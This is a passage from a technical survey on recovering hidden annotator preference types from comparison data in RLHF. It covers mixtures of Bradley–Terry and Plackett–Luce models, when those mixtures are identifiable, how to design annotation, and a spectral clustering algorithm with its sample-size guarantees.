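# Recovering hidden preference types from comparison data: algorithms, guarantees and failure modes in RLHF

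## Hidden preference types and what it means to recover them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on answers that people wrote, and then ask annotators, the people who supply the judgements, which of two answers to the same prompt is better. From these comparisons they fit a reward model: a function r(x, y) that puts a number on answer y to prompt x, with higher numbers for the answers that annotators prefer. Finally they adjust the language model (the policy, π) to make

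E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π, π_ref)

as large as possible. Here π_ref is the fine-tuned model from the first step, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and τ sets the price of moving away from π_ref.

Developers normally fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, but people often disagree in patterns. For example, some annotators want long answers and others want short ones. A latent type is an unobserved group of people who share one reward function or, when the comparisons concern a fixed list of items, one list of item scores. Recovering the types means working out, from the comparisons alone, what each type prefers and what share of the population belongs to it.

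### From one list of scores to several

Most of the theory starts from a fixed list of n items. The Bradley–Terry model attaches a score θ_i to each item i, and item i beats item j with probability

P(i beats j) = σ(θ_i − θ_j), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to a 1929 paper by Zermelo. Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952. RLHF uses the same formula with r(x, y) in place of the item score. Developers choose r by maximum likelihood, which means they pick the function that makes the observed answers most probable.

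The multinomial logit model (MNL) extends this to a slate, a set S of any size from which a person chooses one item:

P(i from S) = exp(θ_i) / Σ_{j in S} exp(θ_j).

The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking from a sequence of choices, and with two items it reduces to Bradley–Terry. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, describe it as drawing balls from a bag without replacement, with one ball per item. Each draw picks one of the remaining balls with probability proportional to its strength exp(θ_i), and the order of drawing is the ranking. If items a, b and c have strengths 6, 3 and 1, the ranking a, b, c has probability 6/10 × 3/4 = 0.45.

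Now let there be K types and m people. Type k has a mixture weight α_k, its share of the population, and its own scores θ_k1, …, θ_kn. The probability that a randomly chosen person prefers i to j is then a weighted average over the types:

P(i beats j) = Σ_k α_k σ(θ_ki − θ_kj).

This is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, and the types are its components. Mixtures of multinomial logits and of Plackett–Luce models have the same form, with those models' formulas replacing Bradley–Terry inside the sum. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) describes the part that matters most for recovery, which is that each person belongs to one type and gives all ℓ answers from it. The probability of a person's full set of answers is therefore the sum over types k of α_k times the product of the ℓ answer probabilities under type k. The answers are independent given the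 type but correlated when the type is not known, and this correlation is the evidence of hidden types in the data.

Papers on RLHF use variants of this set-up. *MiCRo* (2025) lets the mixture weights depend on the prompt, so one group's reward function can count for more on some prompts than on others.

### What averaging hides

Take one prompt with two responses, a and b. Type A prefers a with probability 0.9, a score gap of log 9 ≈ 2.2. Type B prefers a with probability 0.1, a gap of −2.2. If the two types are equally common, a random annotator picks a with probability

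0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives both responses the same score. It would fit a population of indifferent people the same way, and collecting one comparison each from more people only makes the estimate of 0.5 more precise. With a 70/30 split, the average probability of choosing response a is 0.66 and the fitted score gap is about 0.66, which implies a mild preference for a that nobody holds. *PEBS* (2026), which deals with annotators who use a 0–100 rating scale differently, similarly argues that a reward model trained on pooled data fits an average rater who corresponds to no individual annotator.

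In this example, the single model reproduces the population's choices. With three or more items it usually can't, because a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is generally not a Bradley–Terry model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* using two equally common types whose scores for three responses are (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4). Under any single Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of the third response beating the second, plus those of the second beating the first, must equal those of the third beating the first. In the mixture, the third beats the second with probability 0.806 and the second beats the first with probability 0.731. A single model with those two values would have the third beat the first with probability 0.919, but in the mixture the probability is 0.917.

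That gap is too small to detect in real data, but it can be much larger. Suppose three equally common types rank the items a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, with almost no noise. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each about two thirds of the time. No single list of scores can produce this cycle. If all pairs come up equally often, the best-fitting list gives all three items the same score and predicts 0.5 for each pair.

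Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a single Bradley–Terry model can represent the data if and only if there is a positive function h for which the odds of preferring y to y′ equal h(x, y)/h(x, y′) for every pair that occurs. When no such h exists, the usual training objective finds the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average KL divergence from the true choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The fitted model therefore depends on which pairs were collected. In an example from Shirali and colleagues with two equally common types and three responses, raising the sampling share of the third response from 2% to 4% reverses the fitted order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

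A good fit on pairs does not rule out hidden types, either. Suppose type A has strengths of 9, 1 and 9 for responses a, b and c, and type B has strengths of 1, 9 and 1, so that c is a near-copy of a. If the types have equal weights, every pairwise comparison comes out at 0.5, and a single model with equal scores fits the pairs perfectly. That model predicts that people offered all three responses will choose each a third of the time. The real shares are 28%, 44% and 28%, because type A splits most of its votes between a and c, while type B votes mostly for b. Similarly, choices from the full set may not determine choices from smaller sets. *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* (2022) reports an experiment in which a single multinomial logit reproduced choices from the full set exactly. Models with more components then had many optimal solutions, which fit the full set equally well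 but may differ on smaller sets.

### Two ambiguities and the error measure

Two features of these models stay undetermined however much data arrives, and a fair error measure has to ignore both.

The first is the zero point. The formulas use only differences between scores, which don't change when a constant is added to all of a type's scores. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) shifts each type's scores to sum to zero. Another common convention sets one reference item's score to zero. For a reward model, the constant can vary with the prompt and the type, so r_k(x, y) and r_k(x, y) + c_k(x) fit any comparison data equally well.

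Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards leaves the comparison data unchanged, which limits what anyone can do with recovered types. Suppose type A's rewards for responses a and b are 3 and 1, and type B's are 0 and 1. A developer who wants to help the worse-off type picks the response with the higher minimum reward, here b (minimum 1 against 0). If 5 is added to both of type B's rewards, the minimum becomes 3 for a and 1 for b, so the developer picks a instead. This max-min rule needs a common zero point for the types' rewards, which can't be determined from comparisons. Response a has the higher average reward in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak regularity conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards (plus a constant) ranks responses in an order that such shifts don't change.

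The second ambiguity is in how the types are labelled. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) describes it for two Plackett–Luce components. If a and b are their parameter lists and p is the weight of the first, then (a, b, p) and (b, a, 1 − p) give the same distribution of data. With K types, all K! labellings give the same distribution.

The remedy is to centre the scores, try every matching of estimated types to true types, and report the error under the best one:

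error = min over matchings ρ of max over k of { ‖θ̂_ρ(k) − θ_k‖ + |α̂_ρ(k) − α_k| },

where hats mark estimates and ρ(k) is the estimated type matched to true type k. Papers differ in whether they add or take the maximum, and in whether they divide by the size of θ_k, but the minimum over matchings is common to all of them. One matching has to serve for scores and weights together. Say the true types have centred scores (1, −1) and (−1, 1) with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and an algorithm returns (3.9, 6.1) with weight 0.42 and (2.9, 1.1) with weight 0.58. Compared in the order given, this looks hopeless. Centred, the estimates are (−1.1, 1.1) and (0.9, −0.9). Swapped, they are off by 0.1 in each score and 0.02 in each weight.

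Some mixtures have further ambiguities that no convention removes. A well-known analysis used rankings of five candidates to split Irish voters into four blocs. Zhao and colleagues point out that, by their theorem, four-component mixtures on five items are not identifiable, so a different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well.

### Four kinds of recovery

"Recovering the types" can mean several things, and theorems in this field differ in whether they give guarantees for the parameters (each type's scores and weight), the assignment of people to types, the prediction of a new person's choices, or the quality of the final policy. Wu and Yang (2018), in *Optimal estimation of Gaussian mixtures via denoised method of moments*, draw a similar distinction for mixtures of bell curves and note that the parameters can be estimated accurately even when individual observations can't be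 assigned.

The same is true of preferences. Suppose two equally common types prefer the first response with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and we know these numbers exactly. A type's responsibility for a person is the computed probability that the person belongs to that type. After one answer, the likelier type has responsibility 0.6, so the best possible assignment is wrong for 40% of people. With five answers each, on pairs that split the types the same way, it is wrong for 32%, and with 25 answers, for 15%. The error rate falls only with more answers per person, no matter how many people we add.

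Annotators can also be assigned to the correct types even when the types' scores can't be recovered. If annotators compare essays with essays and programs with programs but never an essay with a program, their answers may separate the types cleanly without showing how any type ranks the best essay against the best program. Oh and Shah require the graph of compared pairs to be connected for this reason.

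Predicting the population's choices is the easiest goal to meet, because it doesn't require recovering the true types. If three types are fitted to a population that has two, the fit can split one true type into two copies and divide its weight arbitrarily between them. Every prediction is then right, even though the number of types and their weights are wrong. Recovering the types can also take much more data. In *Weak Limits of Parameter Estimation in Strongly Identifiable Mixture Models* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026), the error in the observable distribution shrinks like m^(−1/2) with m independent observations, but the error in the hidden components shrinks only like m^(−1/4) when the fit allows more components than exist. Surplus components can settle on opposite sides of a true one so that their displacements cancel to first order, which barely changes the observable distribution.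 Wu and Yang find a worst-case rate of m^(−1/6) for two Gaussian components of known variance that may lie arbitrarily close together. Halving the error takes 4 times the data for the observable distribution, 16 times for components at the m^(−1/4) rate and 64 times at the m^(−1/6) rate. Neither result is about comparison data, so the exponents are only a guide here.

Predicting an individual's choices differs from predicting the population's. In the 0.9/0.1 example, 0.5 is the correct forecast for someone who hasn't answered yet, but a poor one for someone who has. If a person chose a once, the responsibility of type A is 0.9, and the chance that a second independent answer agrees is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) aims to infer a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons, given a population of types.

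Choosing a policy also requires deciding whose reward to maximise, which the data cannot settle. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, type A is 90% of the population and gives two responses rewards of 0.5 and 1. Type B, the other 10%, finds the second response offensive and gives them rewards of 0.5 and −10. The second response wins 56% of comparisons, yet its average reward is −0.1, against 0.5 for the first. Training on win rates therefore favours the response with the lower average reward, even when every win rate in the population is known. Conversely, if all types rank the same response first, a method that completely fails to separate the types may still choose it.

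### Counting people and counting comparisons

The total number of comparisons, mℓ, is by itself a poor guide to whether hidden types can be recovered. In the 0.9/0.1 example, if 1,000 people each give one answer, the split is about 500 to 500 whether there are two opposed types or everyone is indifferent. If 500 people each answer the same question twice, independently, about 410 give the same answer both times if there are two types, compared with about 250 if everyone is indifferent.

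Real data sets tend to look more like the first design. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites the January 2024 data from LM Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two language models. That data set has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user.

Sample complexity, the amount of data that suffices for a stated error, can therefore be measured in people or in comparisons. Oh and Shah show that, under their conditions on how different the types are, about K^3.5 n^3 (log n)^4 people suffice to estimate weights and scores, where each person answers ℓ pairs and ℓ can stay small. Wu and colleagues need about K max{n, m} log n (log m)^2 comparisons within each type to estimate the scores of almost every person. Multiplying by the K types and dividing by the m people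 gives the number of answers per person, which is about K² times logarithmic factors when there are about as many people as items. Their bound grows with m because each additional person must be assigned to a type, and they note that this dependence disappears if only the types' scores matter. Here n is the number of items, but one of the two papers uses it for the number of users.

It also matters whether a person's ℓ answers cover different pairs or the same pair. Oh and Shah have each person judge ℓ different pairs, so the data show how preferences on one pair relate to preferences on another. Aiyer and Shao have each person judge the same pair repeatedly on the same task, which measures how strongly that person prefers one option but not how preferences on different pairs are related. They also assume that the repeated answers are independent draws, which is a strong assumption because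 people may remember their earlier answers.

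## Deciding what to ask each person

Before choosing an algorithm, a developer has to decide what to ask each annotator. The usual options are one comparison, several comparisons that share an annotator identifier ("linked" answers), and a ranking of three or more responses or a choice among them. Under some of these designs, no algorithm can recover the preference types, even with unlimited annotators.

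A model is identifiable under a design if different parameters always give different distributions of data, except when they differ only in how the types are labelled. It is generically identifiable if the parameters for which this fails have measure zero, which means that parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would be among them with probability zero.

### Two populations with the same three-item rankings

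Oh and Shah take an example from earlier work with four items and two equally common types, whose members answer without noise. In the first population, half of the people rank a>b>c>d and half rank b>a>d>c. In the second, half rank b>a>c>d and half rank a>b>d>c. If each person ranks three of the items, the results are:

| Items | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | half abc, half bac | half bac, half abc |
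| a, b, d | half abd, half bad | half bad, half abd |
| a, c, d | half acd, half adc | half acd, half adc |
| b, c, d | half bcd, half bdc | half bcd, half bdc |

The two columns agree in every row, so we can't distinguish the populations using one three-item ranking per person. One pairwise comparison per person isn't enough either, because every pair is part of some triple.

Now suppose each person answers two questions: a or b, and c or d. In the first population, everyone who picks a also picks c, and everyone who picks b also picks d. In the second, a goes with d and b goes with c. If we code a and c as +1 and b and d as −1, the answers to each question average 0 in both populations. But the product of a person's two answers is always +1 in the first population and always −1 in the second.

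Noise weakens the contrast but doesn't remove it. Suppose each type gives scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the items in its own order. The two answers then agree in sign for 61% of people in the first population and 39% in the second. Single comparisons now differ slightly too, with a beating c 88% of the time in the first population and 84% in the second. Telling the populations apart takes about 15 times as many people with that comparison as with the linked answers. If everyone's scores for a and b rise by three points, the linked answers don't change, but the gap in the single comparison narrows to 99.3% against 99.0% and the ratio grows to about 130.

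### What one comparison per person leaves open

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what we can learn from anonymous answers to a single question without assuming a formula for them. Each answer counts as +1 for response a or −1 for response b, and each person has an average answer over many imagined repetitions. The mean of these personal averages across the population is μ, and their variance, τ, measures lasting disagreement between people. If 70% of answers favour a, then μ is 0.4, but τ can be anything from 0 (everyone picks a with probability 0.7) to 0.84 (70% always pick a and 30% always pick b). We also can't tell from anonymous answers how many people, if any, have no preference and flip a coin because the form forces a choice.

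Asking the same person the same question twice identifies τ, which equals the covariance between the two answers. In the 70/30 example, two different people disagree 42% of the time, while one person's two answers differ 42% − τ/2 of the time. A "no preference" button shows the share of ties. In simulations with 512 anonymous answers per question, plus at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with the button, Saravanan and colleagues could reliably tell noise, lasting disagreement and ties apart only when they used both the repeated pairs and the button. They generated the data from their own model, so the simulations don't test how people behave.

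τ can be positive even when people want the same thing. Liu and colleagues describe a common model in which annotators differ only in one reliability parameter. If half of the annotators pick a with probability 0.9 and the other half answer at random, a again gets 70% of the answers and τ is 0.16, although nobody prefers b. Linked answers to other questions help here, because an annotator who answers at random will be near 50% on all of them. They help less when the same annotator is reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others, which Liu and colleagues warn can happen.

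Because the Bradley–Terry model links the answers to different questions, one comparison per person can be enough to recover the types. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* proves that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types on five or more items is generically identifiable from the pairwise probabilities alone, even when the mixture weight is unknown.

Four items are too few because they give only six equations for seven unknowns. With n items, each of the two types has n − 1 free scores once we fix its zero point, and the weight adds one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives one probability, and so one equation. Five items therefore give ten equations for nine unknowns.

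Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, so the proof has to count solutions. It multiplies out the denominators to get polynomial equations in the unknown strengths and weight. These have at least two solutions, the true parameters and the same parameters with the types renamed. To rule out a third, the proof uses a result from algebraic geometry that if one non-degenerate test case has exactly two solutions, then almost every case does. An example of a degenerate case is t = 0 in the equation (1 − tx)x = 0, which has one solution there but two at every other t. To avoid such cases, the proof rewrites the equations in a standard form, a Gröbner basis, and checks that none of its coefficients becomes zero at the test case. The test case has strengths 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for one type, 1, 8, 9, 3, 2 for the other and a weight of 0.3, and a computation in the algebra program Magma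 found exactly two solutions. The result extends to larger item sets by induction, because once we know the parameters for the first n − 1 items, the equations for the new item's two strengths become linear.

This theorem is limited in practice. It assumes the probabilities are known exactly, gives no sample size and covers only two types. With three types, counting equations against unknowns in the same way shows that at least seven items are needed. The result also depends entirely on the Bradley–Terry formula. In the noisy four-item example, the difference shifted single-comparison probabilities by a few percentage points at most, and real annotators could easily depart from the formula by that much. Linked answers show how preferences go together without that formula, as long as a person's answers are independent given the type.

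### Rankings and larger slates

A ranking also links several answers, because they all come from one person, but it must include enough items. Zhao and colleagues prove that a mixture of K Plackett–Luce types is not identifiable from full rankings of n items when n ≤ 2K − 1. This bound is tight for two types, so four items are enough in that case, and they conjecture that it is tight for more types too. They also prove generic identifiability for n ≥ 6 and K ≤ ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋!, which allows up to 2 types with six items, 6 with eight and 24 with ten.

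Their construction yields counterexamples, such as the following pair of populations. In the first, 70% of people have strengths of 4, 3 and 3 for items a, b and c, and 30% have 8, 1 and 1. In the second, 20% have strengths of 1, 2 and 2, and 80% have 3, 1 and 1. Every ranking has the same probability in both populations. Item a comes first 52% of the time, second 29% and last 19%, and b and c are interchangeable. Yet everyone in the first population favours a, while a fifth of the second likes it least.

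Adding a fourth item with the same strengths as b does not help distinguish the two populations if people still rank only three items at a time. If they rank all four, a comes first 43.4% of the time in one population and 42.9% in the other. We can then distinguish the populations in principle, but from first places alone, we need about 40,000 people for the difference to reach two standard errors.

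Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, extend the analysis to partial rankings. If people report at most their top p items or rank sets of at most s items, the mixture is not identifiable when p + s ≤ 2K − 1. (If nobody ranks a subset, s counts as 1.) For two types, several richer designs work. In all of them each person needs to give only one ranking or choice:

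| What people report | Result for two types | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison of two items | Generically identifiable with n ≥ 5 | *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* |
| A choice from three items | Generically identifiable with n ≥ 4 | *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* |
| Their top three, or a ranking of four | Identifiable with n ≥ 4 | Zhao and Xia |
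| Their top two, or for some people a comparison of two | Identifiable with n ≥ 4 | Zhao and Xia |
| A choice from two, three or four items | Identifiable with n ≥ 4 | Zhao and Xia |

The second row does not contradict the counterexample above, because items that are exact copies of one another for every type form a set of measure zero. Algorithms also exist for recovering two types from slates of three items.

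For more types, Zhao and Xia show that top-p lists and rankings of s items can together replace full rankings of p + s items. For example, top-four lists and rankings of sets of four are generically enough to identify six types. They leave open whether three or more types are strictly identifiable.

### Two responses or three

These results all assume a small, known number of types. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) drops that assumption. Each response y to a prompt x has a vector of known features ψ(x, y), such as its relevance and style, and each person has a vector β of weights on those features. The reward is the weighted sum β·ψ(x, y). The weights vary across people with some distribution f, which the method is designed to recover.

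They prove that this is impossible in general from one binary comparison per person. Equal numbers of people with weights β and −β cancel out, like the 0.9/0.1 types described earlier, so every comparison splits 50/50. Similarly, a population with 70% at β and 30% at −β gives the same comparison data as one with 40% at β and 60% who are indifferent. A developer therefore couldn't tell whether 30% of people want the opposite of the majority or nobody does.

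One choice per person is enough if each person chooses from three or more responses, according to a theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues take from economics (Fox and colleagues, 2012). The theorem also requires that the moments of f do not grow too fast, which holds for the normal distribution and most other common ones. The features must vary freely over a region around zero, and people's weights must be independent of the prompts and responses they see.

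Asking people to choose among three responses instead of two can show how strongly their preferences conflict. Suppose half the people give three responses rewards of s, 0 and −s, and the other half give them −s, 0 and s. If people choose between only two of these responses, the choices split 50/50 for every s. If they choose among all three, the middle response gets 33% of the choices when s = 0, 24% when s = 1 and 12% when s = 2.

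This does not contradict the theorem that one comparison per person suffices for two Bradley–Terry types on five items. That theorem applies only to mixtures of exactly two types on a fixed list of items, and it allows exceptions of measure zero. Chidambaram and colleagues consider any distribution f, with no exceptions. Their counterexample is one of the exceptions to the two-type theorem, because opposite scores leave only n of the 2n − 1 parameters free.

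The counterexample also requires a population in which some people have exactly opposite weights. It replaces equal numbers of people at β and −β with indifferent people or other opposed pairs. It therefore doesn't apply to a population of two types unless their weights are exactly opposite, but it does apply to a continuous distribution such as the normal, which has people at both β and −β for every β.

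The two theorems also don't cover the amount of data that linked answers provide. The paper's abstract extends the negative result to finite data per user, but the proof covers only one comparison each. The counterexample fails once each person gives two linked answers, because those answers are correlated for opposed types but not for indifferent people. Two linked answers can also identify f more generally. The average coded answer for a given reward difference t is 2σ(t) − 1, which expands in odd powers of t. Single answers therefore determine the odd moments of f, and products of two linked answers determine the even ones. These moments determine f if the weights are bounded and the features vary enough. So a developer who can't show a third response can ask each person a second question instead.

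Recovering each person's β is harder. Chidambaram and colleagues note that it requires more varied comparisons per person as the number of features grows, and a realistic reward model has very many features.

They also compared choices between two responses with choices among three, using simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person answered once, and an EM version of direct preference optimization (a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model) fitted the types. Accuracy for the two opposed personalities was 51.5% and 55.0% with binary comparisons, and 58.4% for both with choices among three. For the third personality, it fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Training with the true labels and plenty of data gave 71–77%. The gain is modest but in the direction the theory predicts, and part of it may arise because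 a choice among three carries more information than a choice between two.

### Identifiers, overlap and the number of answers

The first requirement is an annotator identifier, which can be a random code. Without one, nobody can tell which answers came from the same person. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used data set, has no such identifier. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes each of its records as a conversation with two candidate final turns, one chosen and one rejected. UltraFeedback, another popular data set, was labelled by an AI model, so it has no human annotators to group.

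MultiPref does better. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 comparisons with four annotations each from a pool of 227 annotators, or about 184 answers per person. This advantage can be lost when the dataset is reduced. *ResponseRank* warns that sampling individual comparisons at random may leave some annotators with only one, and avoids this by sampling annotators and keeping all of their comparisons.

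Methods that use fixed items need different people to answer the same questions, as well as identifiers for those people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that in many open data sets each annotator rates a different set of responses. To estimate how answers to two comparisons are related, we need people who answered both. Suppose 1,000 people each answer 10 comparisons drawn at random. If there are 45 possible comparisons (all pairs of ten items), about 45 people will have answered any given pair of comparisons. With a pool of 1,000 comparisons, fewer than one in ten pairs will have even one person in common. A small shared pool is therefore better than a large one, at least for part of the data. Reward models that use features of the text can connect answers to different prompts, but they then rely on those features being right.

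The survey in Zhang, Milli and colleagues' *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) has a nearly ideal design for this purpose. Each of 15,000 people in five countries saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose one of four responses to each, so on average about 1,600 people answered both prompts in any given pair. The paper's public data set, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons and many conversations per annotator. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 sets of prompts and responses, and those sets are the natural place to start looking for types.

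The responses must also differ in ways that divide people. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses independently from each of 21 models, on average only 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values. In the other sets, people who want such answers have no way to show it. Asking a model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%. The condition that features must vary therefore matters in practice, because adding annotators can't compensate when it fails.

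PRISM, a data set of conversations with demographically varied participants, includes participant identifiers. But Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods couldn't learn traditional or security-minded preferences from it because its responses were too alike. Participants also hold their own conversations, so their prompts overlap little and may depend on each person's type. Assigning prompts at random prevents that dependence.

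At least one public dataset already includes rankings of four responses. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released OpenAI's data on prompts that people disagree about, which includes these rankings, annotator identifiers and the reasons people gave.

The remaining choice is ℓ, the number of answers per person. Two answers from the same person are enough to detect that preferences are correlated, and the tensor methods need three. Beyond that, collecting more answers per person mostly reduces the number of people needed. In an example with two equally common types, Oh and Shah's bound on the number of people falls in proportion to 1/ℓ, so the total number of comparisons stays about the same.

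The balance between surveying more people and asking each person more questions should depend on what the developer wants to learn. With a budget of 10,000 comparisons, asking 5,000 people two questions each gives a standard error of at best 0.6 percentage points for the weight of a 30% type. Asking 500 people 20 questions each gives at best 2 points, and the sample would include only about 25 members of a 5% type. But 20 answers are much better than two for assigning individuals to types. The number needed depends on how sharply the questions divide the types. For the 0.9/0.1 types, three answers are enough to assign all but 3% of people correctly, while the 0.6/0.4 types described earlier would need far more. A small pilot that finds the most divisive questions can therefore help more than a larger sample.

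Asking a person more questions helps only if their answers come from the same stable preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from those that express stable preferences to those with no preference behind them. A developer can check for this by repeating a few comparisons later in the session, with the order of the responses reversed, and offering a "no preference" option on some of them.

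## Grouping people first by spectral clustering

The most direct way to use linked answers is to sort people into groups that answer alike, then fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to each group. The sorting is the hard part. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, so two people who each judge 50 random pairs share only about half a pair on average. That is too little overlap to sort people by counting how often they agree. Wu and colleagues instead use spectral clustering, which finds the few directions in which people's answers differ most and compares people only along those.

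### The algorithm

Each of m people compares each pair of the n items with probability p, so each person gives ℓ ≈ pn²/2 answers. The algorithm takes the number of types, K, as given.

1. Split the answers at random into two halves, one for forming groups and one for estimating scores. A few answers go into both halves and equally few into neither, which makes the set of pairs in one half independent of the set in the other.
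2. For each person, take the first half and count each item's wins minus its losses. Divide by √n. The resulting n numbers are the person's net-win vector.
3. Stack the vectors into a table with m rows and n columns, and replace it with the closest table of rank K, in which every row is a combination of the same K rows.
4. Pick a person at random and group them with everyone whose row lies within a distance τ. Repeat with people who have no group yet until there are K groups, and put anyone left over into an arbitrary group.
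5. Fit one Bradley–Terry model to each group's answers in the second half, and give every member of the group those scores.

Suppose a person judges four of the six pairs of items a, b, c and d, and prefers a to b, a to c, c to b and d to c. Item a has two wins (+2), b has two losses (−2), c has one win and two losses (−1), and d has one win (+1). Dividing by √4 gives the net-win vector (1, −1, −0.5, 0.5).

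Counting wins discards information about cyclic preferences. A person who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a gets a zero for all three items, just like someone who never judged them. Under a Bradley–Terry model such cycles are mostly noise, so discarding them helps.

### Why net wins are less noisy

Each answer is coded as +1 if item i wins and −1 if item j wins. When the scores are close together, the expected answer is about (θ_i − θ_j)/2. Because this approximation is linear in the n scores, the n(n−1)/2 expected answers lie close to a linear subspace of n − 1 dimensions. The noise in a person's answers spreads over all n(n−1)/2 dimensions. Computing net wins amounts to projecting the answers onto this subspace, which keeps most of the distance between types but only a fraction 2/n of the squared noise.

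With 100 items, scores spread evenly over a range of 5, and p = 0.1, each person gives about 495 answers. The projection shrinks the distance between the expected answers of two such types only from about 6.5 to 6.4, but it cuts the typical length of one person's noise from 22 to 3.1. The noise falls from more than three times the distance between the types to about half of it.

When score gaps are large, the expected answers no longer lie in the flat subspace, but they stay fairly near it. Wu and colleagues prove that even with noiseless answers, the angle between the vector of expected answers and the subspace approaches only arccos √(2/3), about 35 degrees, as the number of items grows. At that angle, projecting the vector onto the subspace keeps two thirds of its squared length. In their simulations, narrower score ranges gave smaller angles.

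The rank-K step removes more noise by pooling people. Without noise, people of the same type would have identical rows, leaving at most K distinct rows in the table. Keeping only K directions cuts the total squared noise from about pmn to about pK max{m, n}, ignoring logarithms. Clustering the net-win vectors without this step requires on the order of n log m answers per person. When there are about as many people as items, the step reduces this to the K² scaling given earlier, which hardly depends on the number of items.

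Wu and colleagues tested both steps on simulated data with 1,200 people and 1,200 items. They looked for the smallest number of answers per person at which a method misplaced fewer than 5% of people on average. Their full algorithm needed the fewest, clustering the net-win vectors without the rank-K step needed more, and applying the rank-K step to the raw answers did much worse than either. K-means on the raw answers never came close to finding the groups. (K-means alternates between assigning each point to the nearest of K centres and moving each centre to the average of its points.)

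### Why a few misplaced people do little harm

The groups will contain some mistakes, so the final fit has to tolerate answers from people of the wrong type. In maximum likelihood, each answer pulls on the scores by the difference between its result and the predicted probability, which is at most one. At the true scores, the pulls from correctly placed people largely cancel. The pulls from misplaced people may all point the same way, but they add up to at most the number of answers those people gave. The curvature of the log-likelihood, which limits how far a pull moves the scores, grows with the number of answers in the whole group. The error caused by misplaced people is therefore at most proportional to their share of the group.

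For example, suppose a group's true type prefers one response to another with probability 0.9, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.20, and the people misplaced in the group prefer it with probability 0.1. If 1% of the group is misplaced, the fitted gap is 2.11, an error of 4%. If 5% is misplaced, the gap is 1.82, an error of 17%, and at 10% the error is 31%. The error is small when few people are misplaced, though in this example it is three to four times the share misplaced.

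Wu and colleagues prove a general version. If the true group has m/K people, the relative error in its scores is at most a constant times the larger of the share of people misplaced and √(K log n/(pmn)), the error from limited data. The constant includes a factor (e^b + 1)²/(b e^b), where b is the range of the scores. This factor is about 5 for b = 1 and about 30 for b = 5. Wu and colleagues suspect that this growth comes from their proof method.

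### The two guarantees

The main theorems assume that the K types are equally large and that each person answers each pair independently with probability p. Each type's scores are independent draws from a uniform distribution on an interval of length b, shifted to sum to zero. The length b must lie between some small positive constant and 5. When b is 5, the best possible item beats the worst possible item 99.3% of the time.

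The clustering theorem sets τ = pn/√(log n). With probability approaching one as n and m grow, the number of mistakes in each group is at most

512 K max{n, m} log n log m / (pn²).

This is at most a fraction 1/log m of each type when

pn² · m/K ≥ 512 K max{n, m} log n (log m)².

The clustering theorem also covers an extreme case in which b exceeds a multiple of n³ log n and answers are almost noiseless. The method worked equally well in simulations at b = 10, which neither case covers.

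The second theorem combines this bound with the bound for the final fit. Under the same kind of condition on the data, it guarantees a relative score error of order 1/log m for all but a similarly small fraction of people. Clustering people needs more data than estimating the scores.

When there are few types, the number of comparisons the theorem requires scales almost as well as possible. Even with known groups, any algorithm needs on the order of n comparisons per type to estimate the scores and at least one from each person to learn that person's preferences. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the theorem's requirement exceeds this minimum by a factor that grows with K.

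### What the constants imply

With equal numbers of people and items, the clustering condition works out to about 256 K² (log m)³ comparisons per person. For two types, this gives:

| People and items (number of each) | Comparisons required per person | Pairs that exist |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 337,000 | 499,500 |
| 10,000 | 800,000 | 49,995,000 |

With 100 people and 100 items, the condition fails by a factor of 20 even if everyone judges every pair. With 1,000 of each, meeting it requires everyone to judge about two thirds of all pairs.

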